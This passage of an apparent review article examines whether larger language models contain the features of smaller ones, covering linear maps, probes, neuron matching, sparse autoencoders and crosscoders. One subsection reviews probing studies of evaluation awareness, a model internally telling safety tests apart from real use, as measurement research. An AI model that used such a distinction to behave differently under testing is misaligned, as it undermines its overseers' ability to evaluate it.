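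The errors followed the second pattern, with the best predictions along the diagonal of the grid. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one. Other experiments in the paper support this conclusion. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B did not use more of its depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions that need more steps of reasoning.

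A diagonal pattern shows which layers correspond best, but not how much of the large model the small one predicts. The researchers divided each error by the full length of the activation vector, including any part that is the same for every token. A map that only learned the average activation could therefore have a fairly low error. New features that are rarely active would also barely change the error.

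The linear maps go from the small model to the large one, so they test whether the large model has anything the small one lacks. Testing whether the small model's features are a subset of the large model's would require maps in the opposite direction. Csordás and colleagues do provide a rule for choosing layers in such a test, which is to pair those at the same relative depth.

The rule may not extend beyond a single family. When Kotama and colleagues fitted linear maps between all 32 layers of their two models, nearly every pair of layers fitted well, and the layer at the same depth was the best match for only 3 of the 32. They measured the fit on the same text they used to fit the maps, which inflates all the values and may hide differences between layers. By contrast, *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that linear maps between a Qwen and a Llama model of similar size worked only at the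 top of the residual stream. The paper evaluates the maps by the text that the receiving model's output layer produced from them, which may favour the layers closest to the output.

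## Looking for named concepts in models of different sizes

A linear map shows how much of a small model carries over to a large one, but not which concepts do. To find out, researchers can choose a named concept, such as French text or true statements, and look for it in each model. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether the input fits the concept. If probes work on both models, then both models distinguish inputs that fit the concept from inputs that don't.

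Probing models of different sizes for a named concept tests the concept reading one concept at a time. Researchers train a new probe for each model, so probes can find a concept in both a small and a large model even if the two represent it differently. Probes also can't find features nobody has thought to label. A small model's crude or odd features are perhaps the ones a larger model is most likely to lack, and they are also the least likely to have names.

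### Concepts and single neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) is an early comparison of features across model sizes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, compound words, programming languages and facts about people.

They used k-sparse probes, which may read only $k$ neurons. They trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained the probe on these, and repeated this until $k$ had fallen from 256 to 1. If a probe with $k=1$ works well, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. They scored each probe by

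$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of real cases that it detects.

On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this varied by feature. Some features, including many facts about people, gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others seemed to split into separate features. Many, including parts of speech and compound words, stayed much the same or varied without a clear pattern.

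Gurnee and colleagues explain the first pattern with the quantization model, in which larger models add rarer skills. But a new dedicated neuron doesn't have to mean a new feature, because a smaller model may represent the same concept across many neurons. Only a probe with a larger $k$ would then detect it.

Their example of splitting is text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Suppose there are four equally common kinds, and each of the large model's neurons fires on only one kind. The best single neuron then has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its $F_1$ is 0.4. A probe that uses all four neurons still has an $F_1$ of 1, because together they fire on all text in capitals and nothing else.

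Splitting is a proposed explanation for why single neurons sometimes fit a concept less well in larger models, but Gurnee and colleagues did not measure it. Superposition could produce the same scores, because it also makes a probe need several neurons to detect one feature. However, only one of the neurons should fire on each example after a split, whereas several fire together in superposition. The researchers suggest studying splitting more directly by testing whether a few narrow neurons add up to a broad one.

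They also found that a feature can persist in larger models while the neuron that represents it becomes much less important. In each model, they identified a neuron that fires on French text and set its output to zero. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion.

The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons (524,000 compared with 12,000), and removing one had an effect 40 times smaller. This is roughly what we would expect if the larger model spread its processing of French over proportionally more neurons, but only one neuron was tested in each model, so the match could be a coincidence. Removing all the neurons that respond to French together would show whether the larger model still relies on the feature as much as the smaller one does. A probe alone would have missed the change, because it detects whether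 information is present, not whether the model uses it.

### Larger models separate word pairs better and single words less well

The arrangement of concepts can also change without any concept gaining or losing a neuron. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) measured how separate the activations for one label, such as a particular word or part of speech, are from the activations for all other labels. The score is 0 if they overlap completely and approaches 1 if they are fully separate.

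Conklin first trained small transformers, with widths of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. The larger models separated single tokens and parts of speech less cleanly than the smaller ones, but separated pairs of neighbouring tokens more cleanly. They also performed better on the task.

A similar pattern appeared in existing language models. In the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models separated pairs and triples of tokens better and used a smaller share of their representation for single tokens. In BERT, an earlier family of language models, Conklin could vary width and depth independently. Increasing either made single tokens less separate, but only greater width clearly improved the separation of pairs and triples. Conklin didn't test parts of speech in these models.

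The two changes are probably connected. To tell "river bank" from "bank loan", a model has to place "bank" in different parts of its activation space depending on the surrounding words. The activations for "bank" then spread out and overlap more with those for other words. This kind of rearrangement would make the unit reading fail.

Larger models may still encode single words despite their lower scores, because Conklin computed the scores for one dimension at a time in the small transformers, and for groups of 32 dimensions when comparing widths in the language models. Suppose two words differ by half a standard deviation along each of 64 independent dimensions, for a total distance of $0.5\sqrt{64}=4$ standard deviations. In a model with 256 dimensions, a difference of only 0.25 along each gives the same total. A probe that reads the whole vector would do equally well in both models, but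 the score for each dimension would be lower in the larger one. But spreading the difference over more dimensions can't explain the whole pattern, because it should also have lowered the scores for pairs.

### Truth, places and dates

Studies of more abstract concepts mostly find that larger models represent them more clearly, which is compatible with the subset claim. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that, among models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, directions related to truth were less clearly separated in the smaller ones.

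How well a model separates true statements from false ones can depend on how the statements are worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to make this distinction. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On simple statements, the AUC was at least 0.96 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements, and trained new probes on each altered version. The AUC fell as the statements became less predictable to the model, and it fell most steeply in the Llama model with 70 billion parameters. However, the slopes are hard to compare across sizes because the same text can be more predictable to one model than to another. When the researchers instead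 asked the models whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. Larger models may therefore be able to judge statements correctly in some phrasings where the probe fails.

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) looked for truth in value vectors, the directions that single neurons write into the residual stream, and selected those whose activity helps to identify true answers. Accuracy rose from 70% to 78% between Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and from 66% to 70% between Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion. Models of both sizes therefore have such vectors, but the result doesn't show whether those in the larger model correspond to those in the smaller one.

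*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) fitted linear probes to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted a place's coordinates or a date from the activations at the last token of a name.

Some of this information is available from the text itself, since a person's name can suggest a century. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, corrects for this by comparing a probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) with a floor, which is the score that simple properties of the text already give, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows:

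$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, for example, the similar-looking scores of 0.6 and 0.7 cover 25% and 50% of the available range. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on geography, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Part of a larger model's lead in probe scores could likewise come from picking up the same cues in the text more accurately, so comparisons between model sizes need this correction too.

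A probe can have some success even on an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe on a trained network predicted the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988. On a network with the same architecture and random weights, the same probe reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. A probe has more numbers to combine in a wider network, so a fair comparison of sizes needs an untrained control for each size. Limiting the probe to a few neurons, as k-sparse probing does, reduces this problem.

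### Emotions in three sizes of Gemma

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared how Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters represent 171 emotions. Hollowell ran the models on 205,200 short stories, each written to convey one emotion. Hollowell represented each emotion by the average activation over its stories minus the average over all stories, after removing the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

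At every size, the direction along which the emotions differed most ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. In the base models, before any instruction tuning, its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, but its share of the variation among emotions fell from 31.6% in the smallest model to 29.8% and then 26.7%. The larger models still had this feature, but other differences between emotions made up more of the variation. A simple classifier identified the right emotion out of 171 about equally well at each size, so the emotions weren't easier to tell apart overall in the larger models.

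Hollowell also fitted a map between each pair of models, allowing only a rotation and a change of scale. Hollowell used about four fifths of the emotions to fit each map, then used the map to predict the vectors of the rest. Across all pairs of the three base and three tuned models, in both directions, all but two of more than 5,000 predictions were closest to the right emotion's vector. There were no errors when mapping from the largest base model to the smallest, which is the direction that matters for the subset claim.

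This result has simpler explanations, which weaken its apparently strong support for the linear reading within one family of concepts. The maps worked just as well on the fixed vectors that the models assign to tokens before any layer runs. When Hollowell gave the two models different stories, comparing the stories' words matched emotions as well as the fitted maps did. The models may therefore agree largely because stories about the same emotion use similar words. Distillation can also make features match, and Google trained the two smaller Gemma models that way.

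*Whether, Not Which* (2026) tried to reduce the influence of vocabulary by using texts that convey emotions without naming them. Probes trained on one set of texts and tested on another reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85 in Llama models with 1 billion parameters, and 0.92 to 0.94 in Llama and Gemma models with 8 and 9 billion. This suggests that larger models' representations of emotions depend less on particular words.

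The choice of layer also affects these comparisons. The second main direction in Hollowell's data ran roughly from calm to excited, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.50 in the smallest base model and 0.67 in the largest. One layer later in the smallest model, the correlation was 0.66, so nearly all the apparent improvement with size could come from the choice of layer.

Hollowell also tested at which layer an emotion's vector begins to point towards the word for that emotion in the model's output vocabulary. This happened from the first layer in the two smaller sizes, but only halfway through the largest. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes detected emotions best in the middle layers across model families and sizes. The two tests measure different things, since a model can represent an emotion with a vector that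 doesn't yet point towards the emotion's name.

### A concept that some larger models represent less clearly

Researchers disagree about how model size affects models' internal distinction between tests and real use, which matters for safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the distinction becomes clearer with size, following a power law. That analysis left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend.

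In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. For each layer, Manek computed the average difference in activations between answers labelled as test and answers labelled as real use, then used the resulting direction as a probe on 400 new texts. Manek also asked the models directly whether each text came from a test or from real use.

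| Model | Best AUC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

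Neither family shows a steady rise. Manek notes that the best layer is late in most of the smaller models but early in the larger ones, and suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers.

The early peak could also be a result of the method. In Qwen 14B, the probe scored best at the first of the 48 layers, where Manek read the activations before the model had done any computation. Each activation at that point depends only on the current token, so the probe's score can reflect only which words the texts contain. The early peak therefore isn't evidence of a more abstract representation.

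The peak in Gemma 27B is also unreliable. With 400 texts, the AUC of an uninformative probe varies by about 0.03 around 0.5. If all 46 layers were uninformative and independent, the best AUC would typically still reach about 0.56, close to the 0.59 that Manek found.

The Gemma results are still relevant to the subset claim, because the smallest model makes a distinction that is barely detectable in the largest, both in the activations and in the answers. But Manek took a single probe direction from one set of prompts and applied it to very different texts. A probe trained on the test texts might find the distinction in the largest model too, so the results are only weak evidence that the concept has disappeared.

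The Qwen results show that a concept can be readable in a model without affecting its behaviour. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had the highest AUCs in their family but did no better than chance when asked directly. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) similarly found that probes on Qwen3 and Llama-3 models identified emotions better than the models' own answers did. This gap narrowed with size, so some abilities that seem new in a larger model may come from better use of features that smaller models already have.

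## Matching individual neurons

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to name. Researchers can avoid this limit by recording how strongly every neuron in two models fires on the same text and looking for pairs, one from each model, that fire together. This tests whether the subset claim holds for individual neurons. Nearly all such studies compare models of the same size, so they mainly show how many neurons recur when only the random seed or the model family changes.

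### Neurons that recur after retraining

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) developed separate methods for finding one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many matches between networks. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found almost no matching single neurons or small groups of neurons, even in layers near the output that were similar overall.

The main baseline for language models comes from the study of universal neurons by Gurnee and colleagues. They took five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron $i$ in the first version, they searched each of the other four for the neuron with the highest correlation over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the highest correlation they could get from random mixtures of the neurons in a layer, and averaged the result over the four models:

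$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big)$$

A neuron counted as universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 met this threshold, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia 160M, and it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one version usually had one in all of them, and the matches tended to be at similar depths.

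GPT-2 small has about 1,530 universal neurons and GPT-2 medium has fewer, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia 160M has only about 460, even though it has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small. Because two models of equal size differ this much, these results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

### What the recurring neurons do

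The most common universal neurons fire on one particular word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for single letters (18 of the 26), a comma in the previous token, positions in the text, grammatical properties such as negation, and topics such as places in Canada. Some neurons are easier to understand by their effects, which include raising or lowering the probability of a group of tokens such as years, making the model's predictions more or less certain, and switching off an attention head.

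Many of these neurons have near duplicates in the same model. For instance, 105 neurons responded to the start of the text. Duplicates complicate matching because a neuron can have several almost equally good partners.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five versions of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The numbers depend heavily on the cut-off for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4 and only 2.4% passed 0.6.

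Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the other neurons changed little, which is hard to believe if it means the model barely needs 94% of its neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran a better-controlled test on Pythia 160M. Removing 2,672 neurons that had matches in a GPT-2 model did far more damage than removing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. Small models, at least, therefore depend disproportionately on shared neurons.

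### How the number of shared neurons grows

Dravid and colleagues pair two neurons in different models if each is the other's best match among all neurons. They call these Rosetta neurons, after *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which used the same criterion on vision models. They computed correlations over about 10 million tokens. Models can divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share.

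Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, they set no minimum correlation, so the criterion could in principle produce many matches from noise. Suppose two models have $n$ neurons each and all the correlations between their neurons are independent random numbers. Any given pair has the highest of the $2n-1$ values in its row and column of the correlation matrix with probability $1/(2n-1)$. There are $n^2$ pairs, so about $n/2$ would match by chance.

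Two controls show that the real chance level is much lower, presumably because the neurons within a model are far from independent. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size. Shuffling one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same text left only about 20 to 100 matches.

The trained language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5) and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The vision experiments matched image generators with image recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters. In both cases, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, $R = cN^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

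Neuron counts in language models span about a fiftyfold range. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons has $50^{0.6}\approx 10.5$ times as many shared ones, while their share of all neurons falls by a factor of $50^{0.4}\approx 4.8$. Pythia 160M has 2,672 matched neurons, or 7.2% of its total. At this rate, a model with fifty times as many neurons would have about 28,000, or 1.5%.

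The power laws fit closely, but each curve for language models covers only three to six model sizes. The exponent stayed in a similar range when the researchers accepted matches among each neuron's several best partners instead of only the best one. The DINOv3 family of vision models showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints its training places on intermediate representations change how neurons organise features.

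They also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed:

| Model | Neurons | Shared between seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

All these models were trained on the same amount of text, so longer training does not explain the growth (exponent 0.68). The share for Pythia 160M is nearly seven times the share Gurnee and colleagues found, which shows how much the result depends on the definition of a match.

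Shared neurons can also disappear. The two 410M models had 9,770 matches after 1,000 training steps but 3,787 after 10,000. Networks may first develop similar neurons for simple statistics of text and then reuse some of them for other things. The counts don't show whether the early features survive elsewhere in the network.

### Larger models' shared neurons are more specialised

Rosetta neurons also become more selective as language models grow. Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's output favours or suppresses a small set of tokens relative to the rest of the vocabulary. This selectivity increased with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. The proportion of neurons whose images did so rose with model size among Rosetta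 neurons and fell among the rest.

In larger Pythia and Qwen models, the texts that most strongly activate Rosetta neurons are more often code or mathematics and less often general prose or conversation. Randomly chosen non-Rosetta neurons showed no such shift. One Rosetta neuron in Pythia 6.9B picked out JavaScript from code in six languages with an $F_1$ of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript reached only 0.09, barely above chance.

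The number of neurons for prose can grow even as their share of all Rosetta neurons shrinks. If the total grows tenfold while the share for prose halves, there are five times as many neurons for prose. The shift is therefore compatible with a larger model keeping the old neurons and adding specialised ones, but it is equally compatible with the old neurons splitting. For example, a neuron for JavaScript could be one part of what was a general neuron for code in a smaller model.

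### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth by a trade-off between features that compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$. For each feature, they take the neuron most devoted to it and define an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variance that the feature contributes to that neuron divided by the variance from everything else. They assume that a network with $N$ neurons has the scores that solve

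$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N$$

The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy reading of the feature. If the feature has variance 1, the noise has variance $1/s_r$. Reading the neuron reduces the uncertainty about the feature from a variance of 1 to $1/(1+s_r)$, which lowers prediction loss by $\tfrac12\log(1+s_r)$. Increasing $s_r$ by a given amount therefore helps more when $s_r$ is small. The budget is linear because the total variance of $N$ neurons is at most proportional to $N$, and every neuron has a minimum amount of noise.

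At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is a constant. If $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, this gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1 \quad\text{for } r<r_0$$

Integrating these scores from rank 1 to rank $r_0$ gives their total, which must equal the whole budget:

$$\frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1=\kappa N$$

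For large networks the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. If a feature produces a match whenever its score is at least a threshold $\tau$, the last feature to produce one has rank $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, which also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.67.

The model also gives the correlation between two networks' neurons for the same feature. If the interference in one network is unrelated to that in the other, the correlation is

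$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{s_r}{1+s_r}\cdot\frac{s'_r}{1+s'_r}}$$

Dravid and colleagues use this formula for networks of similar size, but it can also be applied to a small and a large one. With $\beta=2$ and $\kappa=1$, $r_0$ is exactly $1+\sqrt N$. For networks of 10,000 and 40,000 neurons, the correlations are:

| Feature's rank | Two small networks | Two large networks | One small, one large |
|---|---|---|---|
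| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 80 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

With a threshold of $\tau=3$, two small networks share about 50 neurons, and two large networks with four times as many neurons share about 100. The feature at rank 80 is among the additional matches. In this model, the small and large networks both represent it, but only the large ones have a clean neuron for it, so a new Rosetta neuron does not necessarily represent a new feature.

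The model implies that the unit reading holds for the most important features, since each of them has a cleaner neuron in a larger network. But this follows from the assumption, shared with the quantization model, that all networks rank the same features in the same order. Dravid and colleagues reproduced the predicted exponents in simulations, but they built the optimal scores into artificial activations. The simulations therefore test the matching method, not whether training divides capacity in this way.

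The value of $\beta$ also lacks independent support. If importance followed the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues' theory implies for Pythia, $\beta$ would be about 1.08 and the number of shared neurons would grow with an exponent of about 0.92, well above the measured range. Importance may differ from frequency, but without that or a similar adjustment, the two theories conflict.

### The missing comparison between small and large models

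Every point on these curves compares two models of similar size, such as Pythia 160M with GPT-2 124M, or Pythia 12B with OPT 13B. The curves therefore don't show how many of the neurons shared by the small pair have counterparts among those shared by the large pair. There seems to be no published study that searches a larger language model for each neuron of a smaller one.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't try this because of the computation needed for all the correlations. That is no longer much of an obstacle. Dravid and colleagues matched models of about 30 billion parameters in roughly 24 hours on eight GPUs. The computation grows with the product of the two neuron counts, so matching a small model to a large one takes less of it than matching two large ones.

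However, counting mutual best matches would count split features as shared. If a feature splits into $k$ equal parts, its best match is one of the parts, and that part's best match is the original feature, even though the two correlate at only about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A better test would compare each small-model neuron's best correlation in the large model with its best correlation in a retrained small model. The capacity model predicts that the large model will match better, as in the last column of the table above, whereas splitting would tend to make it match worse.

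A different problem with methods that assign all neurons at once is that the distance can be above zero even when the large model contains every neuron in the small one. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends one-to-one assignment to networks of unequal size by dividing a neuron's weight among several partners. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same idea to align entire networks layer by layer. Both require every neuron in both models to receive its full share of weight. If a small model has neurons $a$ and $b$, and a large one has $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, half the small model's weight has to go to $c$ and $d$, which makes the distance greater than zero. Without the requirement on the large model's neurons, each small-model neuron would be assigned to its best match, which is what testing the subset claim requires.

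Some studies have instead compared the kinds of neurons found in models of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same arrangement in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons that promote particular tokens become more common in the second half of the network, and neurons that suppress tokens predominate at the end. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found two kinds of neurons in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. The first kind regulates the model's certainty, and the second shifts its predictions towards or away from the general frequencies of tokens. In GPT-2 small, the first kind had a much larger effect than the second on how far predictions departed from those frequencies, while in Pythia 1B the effects were comparable. Finding similar roles across sizes is weak support for the circuit reading, since neither study matched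 individual neurons between models.

Other kinds of neurons become less prominent in larger models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita et al., 2023) examined OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten neurons that fire on particular ranges of positions in the text and together cover all positions. Larger models focused less on absolute position, so they may well drop these neurons, though they could still represent position in some other way. Larger models also had more neurons that never fired, over 70% in some layers of the largest one. Such neurons can't match any others, which may explain part of the falling share of Rosetta neurons in OPT, but not the similar trend between Pythia seeds.

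*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect matches. Under mean-field theory, the neurons in a sufficiently wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't depend on the starting weights. In image classifiers of different widths, the distribution of the neurons' input values had nearly the same shape after training. A wide layer would then be a larger sample from the same population as a narrower one. The larger sample will contain every type of neuron if there are only a few distinct types, but it may contain no close counterpart of a given neuron if neurons vary in many ways at once. On harder tasks, including language modelling, narrower networks began to learn differently from wider ones as training continued.

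### Shared features in unmatched neurons

Most neurons have no counterpart even in a retrained copy of the same model. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if two networks agree exactly in two adjacent layers, even by a weaker standard that ignores individual neurons, then their neurons must match too. If the theorem's assumptions hold for language models, the mismatch between neurons means the models' representations don't agree exactly either. The representations could still be close enough for the models to share most of their features.

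Two networks can share a feature without having matching neurons, because superposition lets them spread the feature over many neurons and mix it with different features in each network. Suppose a feature accounts for 1% of the variance in each of 1,000 neurons, and the rest of the variance is independent between neurons. Each neuron then has a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ with the feature. If another network stores the feature in the same way, and the remaining variance is unrelated between the networks, a neuron from one has a correlation of about $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ with a neuron from the other, which is far too low to identify a match.

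But summing all 1,000 neurons with the right signs strengthens the feature and averages out much of the interference. The sum correlates with the feature at about 0.95, and the sums from the two networks correlate with each other at about 0.91. The unit reading fails completely for these neurons, although a linear map would recover most of the feature from either network.

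## Matching the features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and match the features in the two dictionaries. This can find shared features that neuron matching misses because of superposition. It is the most literal test of the subset claim, because it compares two lists of features. But an SAE's list depends on its dictionary size, training and random seed as well as on the model, so a feature can be missing from the larger model's list even though the model has it.

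### Pairing two dictionaries

Besides several pairs of similar size, Lan and colleagues compared Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M and Gemma-2 2B with Gemma-2 9B. Their method has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record how strongly each dictionary feature fires on each token. The models must divide text into tokens in the same way.
2. Pair each feature of the smaller model with the feature of the larger one whose activations correlate with it most.
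3. Discard a pair if punctuation, spaces or line breaks are among a feature's five strongest tokens, if the two features have none of these tokens in common, or if their correlation is below 0.1.
4. Discard pairings in which several features have the same partner.
5. Measure how similarly the remaining features are arranged in the two models, using SVCCA and RSA on the features' directions, and compare the scores with those of random pairs.

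This process removes most features. Layer 3 of Pythia 70M has a dictionary of 32,768 features. When Lan and colleagues paired it with layer 5 of Pythia 160M, 8,170 pairs remained after the token filters and 4,796 (15%) after they removed shared partners. In their main experiments, about 20% of pairs typically remained. The remaining pairs scored well above random pairs. For layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but random pairs scored close to zero.

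Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, studied the same two Gemma models and paired features in two ways. In one-to-one matching, they repeatedly took the most correlated pair of unmatched features. In many-to-one matching, several features could share a partner. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 with one-to-one matching and 0.69 with many-to-one matching, both times between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Scores were much lower at the ends of the models, around 0.35 in early layers and 0.37 on average for the last layer they tested in the 9B model. Random pairs never averaged more than 0.034.

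### Why these scores cannot reveal a missing feature

Son and colleagues introduced many-to-one matching to see whether the smaller dictionary "can be embedded inside the larger one", which is the unit reading of the subset claim. But this procedure pairs every feature with another, however poor the match. A feature with no true counterpart lowers the overall score slightly, and the result doesn't show which features lack counterparts.

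Suppose a fraction $q$ of the pairs match perfectly apart from a rotation of the space, and the other pairs are unrelated. If there are many pairs and the features are spread in the same way in both groups of pairs, the SVCCA score is about $q$. A score of 0.7 could therefore mean that 30% of the features have no counterpart, or that every feature has a moderately good one. Both cases are far above the random baseline, so beating that baseline only shows that the pairing is better than chance.

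The filters add to this problem. A small-model feature with no counterpart will usually be paired with a feature that fires on different tokens, and the third step discards such pairs. The fourth step discards cases in which two small-model features have merged into one, since both would have the same partner. Removing these pairs suits Lan and colleagues' question about overall arrangement, and they report that other parts of the dictionaries don't match. But the discarded features matter most for the subset claim.

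The method clearly discards many features that both models have, so counting all the discarded features as missing would be just as wrong. Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma models with their instruction-tuned versions, which should have nearly the same features. The method kept about half of the feature pairs for Gemma-1 2B and an average of only 22% for Gemma-2 9B.

The small amount of text is also a problem. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues computed correlations over 30,000 tokens. The SAEs allow 16 active features per token, so each of the 32,768 features fires on about 15 of those tokens on average, and many must fire on fewer. If a feature fires only once in the sample, it correlates perfectly with any feature that fires on that token and nowhere else. Tripling the number of tokens gave similar overall scores, but each feature still fired only about 44 times on average.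 By comparison, Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens to match neurons.

Some groups of related features match better than the dictionaries as a whole. Between the same two Pythia layers, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 pairs of features related to emotions and 0.72 for 32 pairs related to countries, compared with about 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. But between Gemma-1 2B and Gemma-2 2B, the score for countries was not significantly higher than for shuffled pairs. These tests suggest that some families of concepts are arranged similarly in models of different sizes, but they also include only pairs that passed the filters.

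### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can avoid pairing features afterwards by training a single dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this method, the crosscoder, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. For a small model with activations $s$ and a large model with activations $l$ on the same token, a crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths and rebuilds both models' activations from it:

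$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u_i\cdot s + v_i\cdot l + c_i\big),\qquad \hat s = b_s+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\,s},\qquad \hat l = b_l+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\,l}$$

Each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model. If a feature matters in only one model, its direction in the other should have a length close to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^{\,s}\|}{\|d_i^{\,s}\|+\|d_i^{\,l}\|}$$

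A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a value near 1 means only the small model has it, and a value near 0 means only the large model has it. If the small model's features are a subset of the large model's, no features should have values near 1.

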